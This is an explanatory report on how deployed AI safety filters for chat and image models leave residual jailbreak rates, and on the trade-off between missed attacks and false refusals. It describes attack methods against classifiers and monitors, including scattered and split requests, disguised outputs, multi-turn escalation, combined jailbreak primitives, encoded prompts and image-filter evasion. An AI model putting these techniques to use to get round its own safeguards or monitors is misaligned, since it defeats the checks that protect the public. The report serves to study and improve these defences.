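# Residual jailbreak rates in deployed AI safety filters, and the economics of fixing them

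## What safety filters do and what a residual bypass rate is

Safety filters are the technical measures a developer builds around an AI model to stop it from producing prohibited output, such as a synthesis route for a nerve agent, working malware or sexual images of children. Companies that offer chat and image models to the public use these filters, which stop most prohibited requests but miss some. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. A *bypass* is one instance of prohibited output getting past all the safeguards. The *residual bypass rate* is the share of hostile attempts that succeed with all safeguards running. Anyone who quotes this rate has to say which attempts it covers, because clumsy and skilled attacks on the same filter give very different figures.

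Developers do not expect the rate to reach zero. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, that some widely reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model, and said it aims to make them slow and laborious to find. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly said in remarks reported in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* that what matters is how much effort a jailbreak takes, since enough effort deters most people.

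Providers look for weaknesses by *red-teaming*, meaning authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in a given test that end in a bypass. It is a residual bypass rate only if the testers left every safeguard on, but developers often test one layer by itself.

### The layers a request passes through

The provider knows something about an account before any of its text reaches the model. OpenAI runs separate access programmes for vetted security researchers and life-science organisations, who get help that the standard filter would block. It applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, and can suspend or ban them. Anthropic also uses signals of an account's trustworthiness to avoid blocking legitimate work. These controls matter most where knowledge is *dual use*, serving both legitimate and harmful ends.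 For example, a vaccine laboratory and someone planning an attack can use the same words to ask why a virus culture failed.

The input classifier comes next. A *classifier* is a model that scores a request, an answer or a whole exchange for prohibited content and triggers a block above a threshold. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trains them. Its researchers list permitted and forbidden content (recipes for mustard are permitted, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not), use Claude to generate many examples of both, and add translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. The research paper on the system, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a further use for the input classifier, which can catch requests that try to get around the output classifier later in the process. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards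 for Claude* (2025), the company can also steer the answer to a flagged request instead of blocking it, by adding instructions to the model's system prompt, the standing text that precedes the user's words.

The model may still refuse a request that reaches it, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This layer used to be weak on its own. When Anthropic ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against a 2024 version of Claude with no classifiers, the model blocked 14% of them. Training has since improved. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts about severe biological harm, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI built the set from attacks aimed at earlier models, although half the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training.

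While a model writes an answer, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers at each step and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has a system of this type that pauses the text being sent to the user when the activations look suspicious. A separate check of the content then either blocks the text or lets it resume.

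An output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. In their final design, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system acts on a weighted average of the two scores. The filter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The same principle applies to other media, and OpenAI (2025) described classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time.

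When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. A harmless request that the safeguards block or send to a weaker model counts as a *false refusal*. Testers also need to know whether a classifier or the model itself refused. Anthropic reports both to programmers under one "refusal" code, and a separate field identifies the classifier.

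The last layer reviews conversations after the model has answered. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude write a short, hidden safety assessment of conversations immediately afterwards. According to company figures reported in Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, these assessments on Fable 5 flag 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both miss. Anthropic can tolerate the 1% because a flag only marks the conversation for investigation and doesn't block the user. Reviewing logs also catches activity that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as an influence operation spread over hundreds of innocuous requests.

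How much a second layer helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. The scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did.

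### Why moving the threshold cannot remove both errors

Call a classifier's score *s* and its threshold *t*. The system blocks whatever scores *t* or more, which leaves two kinds of error:

- Miss rate: M(*t*) = the probability that *s* < *t*, given a harmful request.
- False-refusal rate: F(*t*) = the probability that *s* ≥ *t*, given a harmless request.

Lowering *t* reduces M and raises F, and raising *t* does the reverse. Both can be zero only if every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. In practice the two groups overlap, because attackers disguise harmful requests as harmless ones and plenty of legitimate chemistry, virology and security work resembles an attack. Even a filter that understood text perfectly could not separate harmful from harmless dual-use questions, because the difference lies in who is asking, which is why account controls exist.

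A provider therefore picks a point on the curve. In their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This fixes how often ordinary users are refused and lets the miss rate vary. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set the classifiers to fire on many requests that it knew were probably benign, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe would pass. The probably harmless requests that a provider blocks on purpose, so that fewer harmful ones get through, form a *safety margin*. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch and expected users to find it frustrating. Tech Jacks Solutions relayed an early company figure that under 5% of sessions fell back to a weaker model. That figure is not directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries above, because one session can hold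 dozens of queries.

An outside test of OpenAI's models illustrates the trade-off between missing harmful requests and refusing benign ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent the safeguarded systems requests that it thought they should refuse and others that it considered benign. GPT-5.6 Sol let through 33.8% of the requests it should have refused and refused 1% of the benign ones. Astra let through 17.1% and refused 4.7%, which is about half the rate of misses and almost five times the rate of false refusals. Astra is a different model with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, but both error rates moved in the direction that a lower threshold would produce.

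Only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. The older pair of classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.073% of live traffic, and red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier refused 0.038%, and red-teamers found 2 in 226,000 queries, but it used 50% more compute. The vulnerability counts are small and the two systems guarded different Claude models, but changing the threshold alone could not have lowered both rates.

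### Several rates under one name

The simplest bypass rate is measured per attempt. Anthropic's 10,000 synthetic prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. A per-attempt rate makes it easy to compare two versions of a filter, but it applies only to the set of prompts tested. Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper, summarised in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use.

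A single average also hides differences between types of request. In OpenAI's test of Astra without its production safeguards, 1.8% of attempts involving severe biological harm succeeded, compared with 8.5% of those involving cyberattacks.

The per-attempt rate understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can try again after each failure. OpenAI therefore also reports results by attacker budget. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The measured rate also depends on what counts as a bypass. In a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded version of Claude. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 (2.4%) got past at least one question and four (0.03%) got past all eight. One of those four had what Anthropic accepted as a *universal jailbreak*,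 a single reusable technique that works on most prohibited requests in a domain.

Studies set different cut-offs for "most". Anthropic's demonstration required success on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, and also count any attack that answers more than five of eight in sufficient detail as a high-risk vulnerability. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) expresses robustness as the money an attacker would spend to find such a jailbreak.

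The number of bypasses per million live requests is the rate most directly relevant to the public. Red-team exercises cannot measure it, because it also depends on how many live requests are hostile and how skilled the attackers are.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 1 billion requests a month, of which 1 in 10,000 is hostile. Its filter lets through 5% of the hostile requests and refuses 0.05% of the harmless ones.

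| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless requests | about 500,000 | about 999.4 million | 999.9 million |

The filter blocks about 595,000 requests, and about 84% of them are harmless. Because of the base-rate effect, false refusals outnumber correct ones even though the filter has a tiny error rate on harmless requests and a high success rate against hostile ones. There are simply far more harmless requests. An ordinary user would barely notice one false refusal in 2,000 requests, but the false refusals fall mostly on people who work in virology or network security, who would notice them.

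The residual bypass rate here is 5% per hostile attempt, or 5 bypasses per million live requests. If hostile requests were ten times as common, the rate per attempt would stay at 5%, but monthly bypasses would rise to 50,000 and the harmless share of blocked requests would drop to about 34%. If the provider instead lowered the threshold, halving the misses to 2.5% and doubling the false refusals to 0.1%, it would prevent 2,500 bypasses a month and add about 500,000 false refusals, or 200 for each bypass prevented.

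Whether 200 is acceptable depends on what the bypasses contain, and largely on their *uplift*, meaning the help they give an attacker beyond what other available tools and sources already provide. Few people would be troubled by five thousand insulting poems a month, but a single complete protocol for a pathogen might be intolerable. OpenAI is less worried about one biological answer getting past one layer because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That argument is weaker where one answer is enough to do the damage.

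For now, the provider mostly makes this judgement itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient, with possible review by an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The provider hears from customers about false refusals, but the victims of a bypass may never have used the product. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that governments could write into their purchasing rules, which would take part of the decision away from the provider. The question throughout this report is what residual bypass rate is low enough, for which harms, and who should decide.

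## Where filters on chat models fail

Attacks on chat filters fall into a few classes, each exploiting a weakness in a particular layer. Rewording a harmful request can get it past the model's trained refusals. Splitting the request into harmless-looking parts can get it past an input classifier, and disguising the answer can get it past an output classifier that reads the answer without the question. A conversation that escalates slowly can get past any check that scores one message at a time. Attackers often combine these methods, so a provider that has fixed each weakness separately may still be vulnerable to a combined attack.

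### Reframed requests and trained refusals

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises two reasons, identified by Wei and colleagues, why refusal training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful as well as safe, and an attacker can word a request so that the model favours helping over refusing, for example by claiming an educational or research purpose. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language and reasoning from a vast amount of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand and answer a request in a style that its refusal training never covered.

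*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which rewording a request removes the refusal even though the intent is unchanged. The paper's remedy is to pair 100 harmful requests with rewritten versions and train the model to give the rewritten version the same refusal it gives the plain one. Its test used 100 other requests, rewritten in the same format. Success on that test would show that the model had learned to ignore this kind of rewriting, but not how it handles framings nobody has collected yet.

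Models can also learn to refuse based on the wrong features of a request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how models come to associate harmless cues in the training examples with refusal, and later refuse innocent questions that contain those cues. The paper is about false refusals, but the same association plausibly helps attackers, who can reword a request to leave the cues out. If so, adding more refusal examples could make the model refuse more harmless questions without making it much harder to jailbreak.

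A reframed request may get past a model's refusal even though the model still internally represents the request as harmful. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reviews experiments on open-weight models. Researchers found that these models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and that some attacks weaken the refusal signals while leaving the representation of harmfulness intact. This would help explain why a probe reading the model's activations can flag an exchange in which the model didn't refuse. According to the paper, the experiments don't establish whether the same holds for requests about scientific research, which account for much of the dual-use difficulty.

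### Split requests and input classifiers

An input classifier scores text before the model processes it, so it is less reliable when no single passage is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues found this weakness in Anthropic's earlier system, which had separate input and output classifiers. In what they call a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters fragments of a harmful question through a long, otherwise harmless input, such as a large body of code. The input classifier doesn't reassemble the question, so it lets the text through, and the model then puts the question back together.

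An attacker can also spread the parts over several requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal although none of them achieves it alone. This is harder for a filter to catch than a reconstruction attack, because the pieces never have to appear together as a harmful question, and even a classifier that judged each request perfectly on its own would pass them all.

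Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, meaning models that run in a loop and can use tools such as email. Each attack splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that raised the alarm at message 1 would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, while waiting until message 71 would be too late to prevent the theft. The researchers therefore credited only a first alarm that came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal.

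The monitors did well on the usual measure, which ignores timing. Those that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks, meaning a random harmful transcript outscored a random harmless one 95% of the time. But every monitor tested did poorly at raising its first alarm inside the window. A provider could therefore report a high detection rate for split requests and still suffer most of the bypasses, because many alarms come at the wrong time. In the decomposition attacks, one model wrote the agent's replies and simulated the tools, so the exact scores may not carry over to live systems.

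The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from a document or tool result that the agent reads, and the user may be innocent. Monitors that evaluated the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on these attacks, barely better than guessing, while monitors that evaluated the agent's actions scored 0.99. At least for this kind of attack, what the monitor evaluated mattered far more than how much text it could read.

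### Disguised answers and the exchange classifier

An output classifier has an advantage over an input classifier because it reads what the model has written. Attackers respond by having the model disguise its output. Cunningham and colleagues call this output obfuscation, and it was the second weakness they found in Anthropic's earlier system. Attackers had models replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words, or answer in metaphors. The request sets up the disguise, so an output classifier without access to the request sees only harmless-looking text. Some other disguises, such as standard text encodings, are easier to handle because a classifier can decode them without context.

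The two weaknesses are worse together. Scattering the question gets it past the input classifier, and disguising the answer gets it past the output classifier, so neither classifier receives readable harmful text.

Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. Like an input classifier, it first scores the prompt alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier then scores each new batch of text in the context of the whole conversation. This makes disguised answers easier to catch because the classifier has access to the instructions that set up the disguise. It also gives the system a second chance to catch scattered requests, because the model often reassembles the question as it begins to answer. The reassembled question resembles the ciphers that developers already train input classifiers to block.

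The researchers used their standard input classifier on whole exchanges rather than training a special model, which suggests that much of the improvement came from giving the classifier more text. Some of the improvement may have come from model size, because the output classifier it replaced was smaller.

The red-team counts given earlier favour the exchange classifier, but the evidence is thinner for the most complete jailbreaks, which answered all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found four of these against the earlier pair and one against the exchange classifier, though they sent the earlier pair about three times as many queries. The one against the exchange classifier did take longer to find, at 100 hours compared with an average of 27 for the other four.

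The two later designs held up better, but not completely. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, found one that got either design to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first of the two, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Judging the exchange as a whole therefore stops many of the disguised attacks that would otherwise succeed, though well-equipped attackers can still get some through.

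*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full account of FAR.AI's testing, recommends that providers also monitor the model's hidden reasoning, which it writes before its answer. The reasoning may show that the model is complying even when the answer is encoded or in another language. An attacker also has less control over how the reasoning is written, because the provider doesn't have to train the model to follow the user's style instructions there.

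### Gradual escalation and single-message checks

*BioShield* (2026), which proposes a filter for biological models, describes a typical case of escalation. A chat model's filter blocks an openly harmful first question. The attacker switches to acceptable questions about history and epidemiology, which keep the conversation near the topic, and eventually returns to the original aim in more general terms. The model then gives useful operational detail, even though no message after the first had to cross the refusal threshold.

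Escalation works because the earlier messages, including the model's own answers, make the next step look small. People are particularly good at escalation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites a collection of 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks in which skilled attackers exploited the coherence of a conversation in ways that automated single-message attacks did not reproduce.

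*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematic survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, tested whether long conversations succeed only because they involve more queries and a longer context, by comparing attacks with matched increases in each. It found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the harmful aim across the conversation. Limiting conversation length would therefore be a crude defence.

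Li and colleagues divide these attacks into four types according to how the attacker organises the aim:

- *Dialogue escalation* shapes one conversation step by step.
- *Strategy refinement* keeps the same target and changes the approach in response to the model's answers.
- *Trajectory branching* runs several conversations at the same target and uses what happens in one to steer the others.
- *Session splitting* gives separate conversations different parts of the task and combines the answers elsewhere.

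A filter that reads a whole conversation may catch escalation and refinement. To catch branching and splitting, it sometimes has to link several conversations. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on escalation and refinement, so their conclusions about branching and splitting rest on analysis.

Several groups have built filters that read the whole conversation. *SpecGuard* (2026) lists designs that accumulate a safety estimate from message to message, and one that looks for the earliest point at which the conversation as a whole would deliver a harmful capability. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler compress each message into a short numerical summary and use a small second model to compare the summaries. This takes less computation than rereading the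 full text every time. On 14,038 conversations, their detector reached an F1 score of 0.94, about 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false-positive rate.

An F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Pramod and colleagues avoid it because it depends on how common attacks are in the test set. In live traffic, a much larger share of the alarms would be false because of the base-rate effect. The result also comes from a company that sells security products. In *BioShield*'s preliminary experiments, a scanner that considered recent messages reduced the success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks to 22.7%.

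Session splitting is likely to remain the hardest case. A provider can review one account's logs together, but an attacker can spread the questions across several accounts. If the attacker puts some of the questions to a competitor's model, no single company has the whole record.

### Why combinations get past filters that block each trick

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which they call primitives, from published research, code repositories, online forums and their own work. They sorted the primitives by the role each plays in an attack.

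| Role | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document |
| Augmentation | 21 | Makes the model likelier to comply without carrying the request, for example through a persona or a false claim of authority |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the content, for example by encoding it or turning text into an image |
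| Follow-up | 6 | Adds a fixed message after the model's first answer, for example to ask for more detail |

An attack in their tests has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. They allow only one transformation because models often can't understand text after several. That still leaves more than 100 million valid combinations.

This explains why patching individual tricks gives limited protection. A patch that recognises a prompt's published wording doesn't address the mechanism behind it. Providers block the exact prompts that circulate in public, so Timm and colleagues expected copied prompts to work badly and wrote new ones that used the same mechanisms. Combined tricks can also act on different layers. For example, a transformation may hide the request from a text filter while a persona weakens the model's own refusal.

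Mismatched generalisation adds to the problem. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* hypothesises that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training. A developer could train a model against each of the 67 primitives separately and still cover almost none of their combinations.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues finished testing 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. A combination counted as universal if it met FAR.AI's three-quarters cut-off in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the red-teamer's were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6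 Sol.

The red-teamer's advantage came from choosing primitives that tend to work. The expert combinations did best in nearly the same domains as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Expertise made the attacks more efficient but didn't uncover a different set of weak points, so cheap random testing can show a provider where the weak points are.

The two clean results show that a provider can block common combinations. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. But the test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The researchers advise providers to test combinations and to turn each jailbreak they find into a reusable template, so that they can test the next version of the filter against the whole family of attacks.

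### What the impossibility theorem covers

More training can't close every gap in an input filter that runs much faster than the model it guards, at least in the worst case. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves this.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation, and adding more computers doesn't shorten the wait. In the best-known version, from 1996, the solution is the number r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can calculate this number quickly, while anyone else has to start with r and square t times in a row. Cryptographers believe no shortcut exists but haven't proved it.

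The gap in speed between the filter and the model makes evasion possible. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in the random choices behind an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. The filter can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, so it must either let the harmful requests through or refuse ordinary users.

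Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, state the result more exactly. Take any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, and a model that needs about t steps for each piece of text it produces. Then there exist a modified model and an adversarial source of prompts with three properties:

1. The adversarial prompts make the modified model answer harmful requests.
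2. The modified model behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts.
3. No filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps can reliably tell the two sources apart, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1.

Whether the theorem applies to a filter depends on how much less computation the filter uses than the model. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply only to filters limited to well under a million steps. It would not cover a filter that used a tenth of the model's computation, or 100 billion steps. Ball and colleagues point out that real filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, and conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The theorem shows that a filter using very little computation compared with the model can't give a guarantee, but it doesn't establish that ratio.

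The theorem also doesn't show that any deployed model is open to jailbreaks. As Marinov and Fitzgerald explain, the modified model is a purpose-built wrapper that looks for a hidden puzzle in each prompt and solves it. The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but ordinary training isn't known to produce one. It doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although, according to the notes, someone who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* goes further than the proof in concluding that there will always be a way through any filter-based system.

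A second theorem in the paper covers output filters, even those that run for longer than the model, but it depends on cases where the harm in an answer is very hard to detect. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, and a plainly written recipe for a toxin is one of those cases. The theorems also treat the filter as external to the model, which a probe that reads the model's activations is not. This may be a reason to prefer probes over ever larger input filters.

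Practical attacks exploit the same gap much more simply. Ball and colleagues tested two small public filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and between 66% and 88% when they were encoded. ShieldGemma already let through 79% in plain text, so encoding made less difference. The experiment used versions of language models that answer harmful questions when unfiltered, so the results don't measure how well a model's own refusal training would have stopped these prompts.

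Quanta Magazine also describes a related attack by other researchers, which got encoded requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The attack used a code that the model could read and the filter could not, rather than real cryptography. A provider can fix this kind of failure by training the filter on common encodings or by judging the answer along with the request. The theorem implies only that no list of such fixes would prove a fast input filter safe.

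### Uneven protection within one model

The time it takes to jailbreak a model can depend heavily on the topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies describes a model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak on the biological misuse that its safeguards targeted, but about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Davies calls time a rough measure, and his team is far more skilled than most attackers, but a thirtyfold difference is unlikely to be noise.

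Davies attributes the difference to deliberate investment. When he entered the field, he says, people thought smarter models might understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. In a competition his team ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. Targeted work made a much larger difference. One model was broken in about ten minutes with a publicly known attack, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours to break. Companies had added protections such as separate classifiers and extra robustness training, Davies says, but his team had still broken every model it had tried.

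Similarly, FAR.AI's expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

A classifier blocks only the kinds of content its developers trained it to detect, such as the weapons topics that Anthropic's exchange classifier covers. For other requests, the main safeguard is the model's own refusals, which users can get around by reframing the request. To cover another topic, the provider has to define what is prohibited, produce training examples and red-team the result. The added coverage also requires more computation and causes false refusals for a new group of users. Providers have more reason to accept these drawbacks for weapons that could kill thousands of people than for abusive language.

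As a result, public evidence about a model can look contradictory when it isn't. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse on the same day someone posts a screenshot of the model producing toxic text. Davies gives this as one reason outsiders find it hard to judge how secure models are.

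## Where filters on image models fail

Much like chat services, image services check the request, alter the model and check the result. But whether a picture is harmful can depend on who is in it, how old they are and whether they consented, and a classifier can't reliably work that out from the image. This problem is rarer in chat.

### What each stage can see

A request to an image service passes through up to five stages, though few services describe publicly which ones they use.

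| Stage | What it works on | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | The user's words | What the generator will draw from them |
| Prompt rewriting | The user's words, which a language model expands or softens | What the finished picture will look like |
| Upload check | The photo the user supplies | Whether the person in it has agreed to the edit |
| Generator, sometimes with concepts removed | The final prompt and any photo | Who is asking and why |
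| Output classifier | The finished image | The request, the original photo, or the subject's real age |

Providers often rewrite prompts to improve the picture rather than for safety, since longer prompts tend to produce better images. Rewriting may remove a prohibited element, but it may also make a vague request more explicit, so careful providers check both the original and rewritten prompts.

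*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) distinguishes safety checkers, which filter out unwanted content, from concept removal methods, which steer the generator away from that content during image generation or retrain it to avoid it.

Providers can also rent classifiers. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested two widely used moderation services in their default settings, running text through both OpenAI's and Microsoft's, and images through Microsoft's. A classifier that receives only the finished picture can't compare it with the original photo, even though the harm may lie entirely in what was changed. The nearest equivalent to Anthropic's exchange classifier would examine the request, the uploaded photo and the result together.

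### Stable Diffusion's filter in 2022

Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion to the public in 2022 with a filter on its output. The company published the filter's code but didn't document what the filter blocked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked this out from the code.

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and gives a picture an embedding close to that of a matching caption. Call the embedding of a generated image *v* and the embedding of a prohibited concept *c*ᵢ. The filter blacks out the image if, for any of 17 concepts,

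cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) = (*v* · *c*ᵢ) / (|*v*| |*c*ᵢ|) > *t*ᵢ

where *t*ᵢ is that concept's threshold. If the image also resembles one of three "special care" concepts, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds and so blocks more.

The developers had published the embeddings without the words behind them, to spare users the explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly by trying candidate words until the embeddings matched. All 17 were sexual, and the three special care concepts described children. The list didn't cover violence or gore, so the filter let through violent images, including violent images of children.

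The filter also missed some of the sexual images it was supposed to catch. It compares the whole picture with each concept, so an explicit element counts for less when the picture contains many other things. In one example, explicit images got through about half the time. The researchers suggested checking parts of an image separately, but thought cleaning the training data would probably help more than any output filter.

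The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump close to one of the prohibited concepts.

### How prohibited images get through

A prompt check fails when it passes wording that the generator can still turn into a prohibited picture. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) describes several families of attack that exploit this, including artistic and educational framings. All use ordinary language and need no access to the model. *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models* (2025) reports that less overt prompts get past text filters more easily but are less likely to produce the prohibited picture. The paper's own prompts, written for generators that keep a person's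 face recognisable, got past every text filter in the test 40.56% of the time.

Some wording is harmful only to people who know the culture it refers to. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested such prompts and a control set on five openly available generators, each with a text filter and an image filter. On average, 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts passed both filters, compared with about 88% of the control prompts. The image filters' misses were nearly independent of the text filter's, but that made little difference because the text filter let through 98.9% of the culture-specific prompts and the image filters let through between 95% and 98.9%.

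Removing a concept from an image generator often leaves some way of reaching it, because removal mostly weakens the link between particular inputs and a kind of picture. The model can still draw the component parts, many of which are needed for harmless pictures. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) presented an automated tool that developers can use to find prompts that still produce the unwanted content. *SteerDiff* (2024) proposed steering the generator away from unsafe content and reported that this beat the rival defences, but 25.36% of one set of attacks aimed at nudity still succeeded.

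Requests to edit photos resemble the split requests that get past chat filters, because each part can look harmless on its own. The upload check receives an ordinary picture of a clothed person, and the instruction may mention only a garment or a pose.

Even a filter that read the finished image perfectly couldn't decide every case. A picture of an adult in swimwear may look the same whether she posed for it or a stranger made it from her holiday photo. Estimates of age from appearance are least useful for people near 18, where a small error can change the picture's legal status. The service has some information that the image doesn't show, such as whether the user uploaded a photo and whose account first posted it. A rule against sexualised edits of any uploaded photo of a person is therefore much easier to enforce than a rule against such edits without consent, but it also blocks people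 who want to make them to pictures of themselves.

### Rates on commercial services

Research on image attacks often uses "bypass rate" for the share of prompts that a filter lets through, whether or not the resulting picture is prohibited. *Multimodal Prompt Decoupling Attack on the Safety Filters in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) shows why this measure can mislead. Every attack in its comparison scored 100% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 because that model had no filter. On Midjourney, a commercial service with the strictest filters in the comparison, one earlier method got 92% of its prompts through. The paper's own method, which divides a request between text and an image, scored 83%, but the paper reports that its pictures remained relatively harmful, so bypass rates alone would misidentify the more serious attack.

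*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks* counts an attack as successful when a system produces restricted imagery, which is closer to a true bypass. The highest success rate across the several current systems and all the types of wording it tested was 74.47%, which shouldn't be treated as typical.

The count also depends on how the images are judged. *PromptSafe* (2025) measures an "unsafe ratio", the share of generated images that an automated checker classifies as unsafe. This method is cheap to run on thousands of images, but it misses any harm the checker can't detect.

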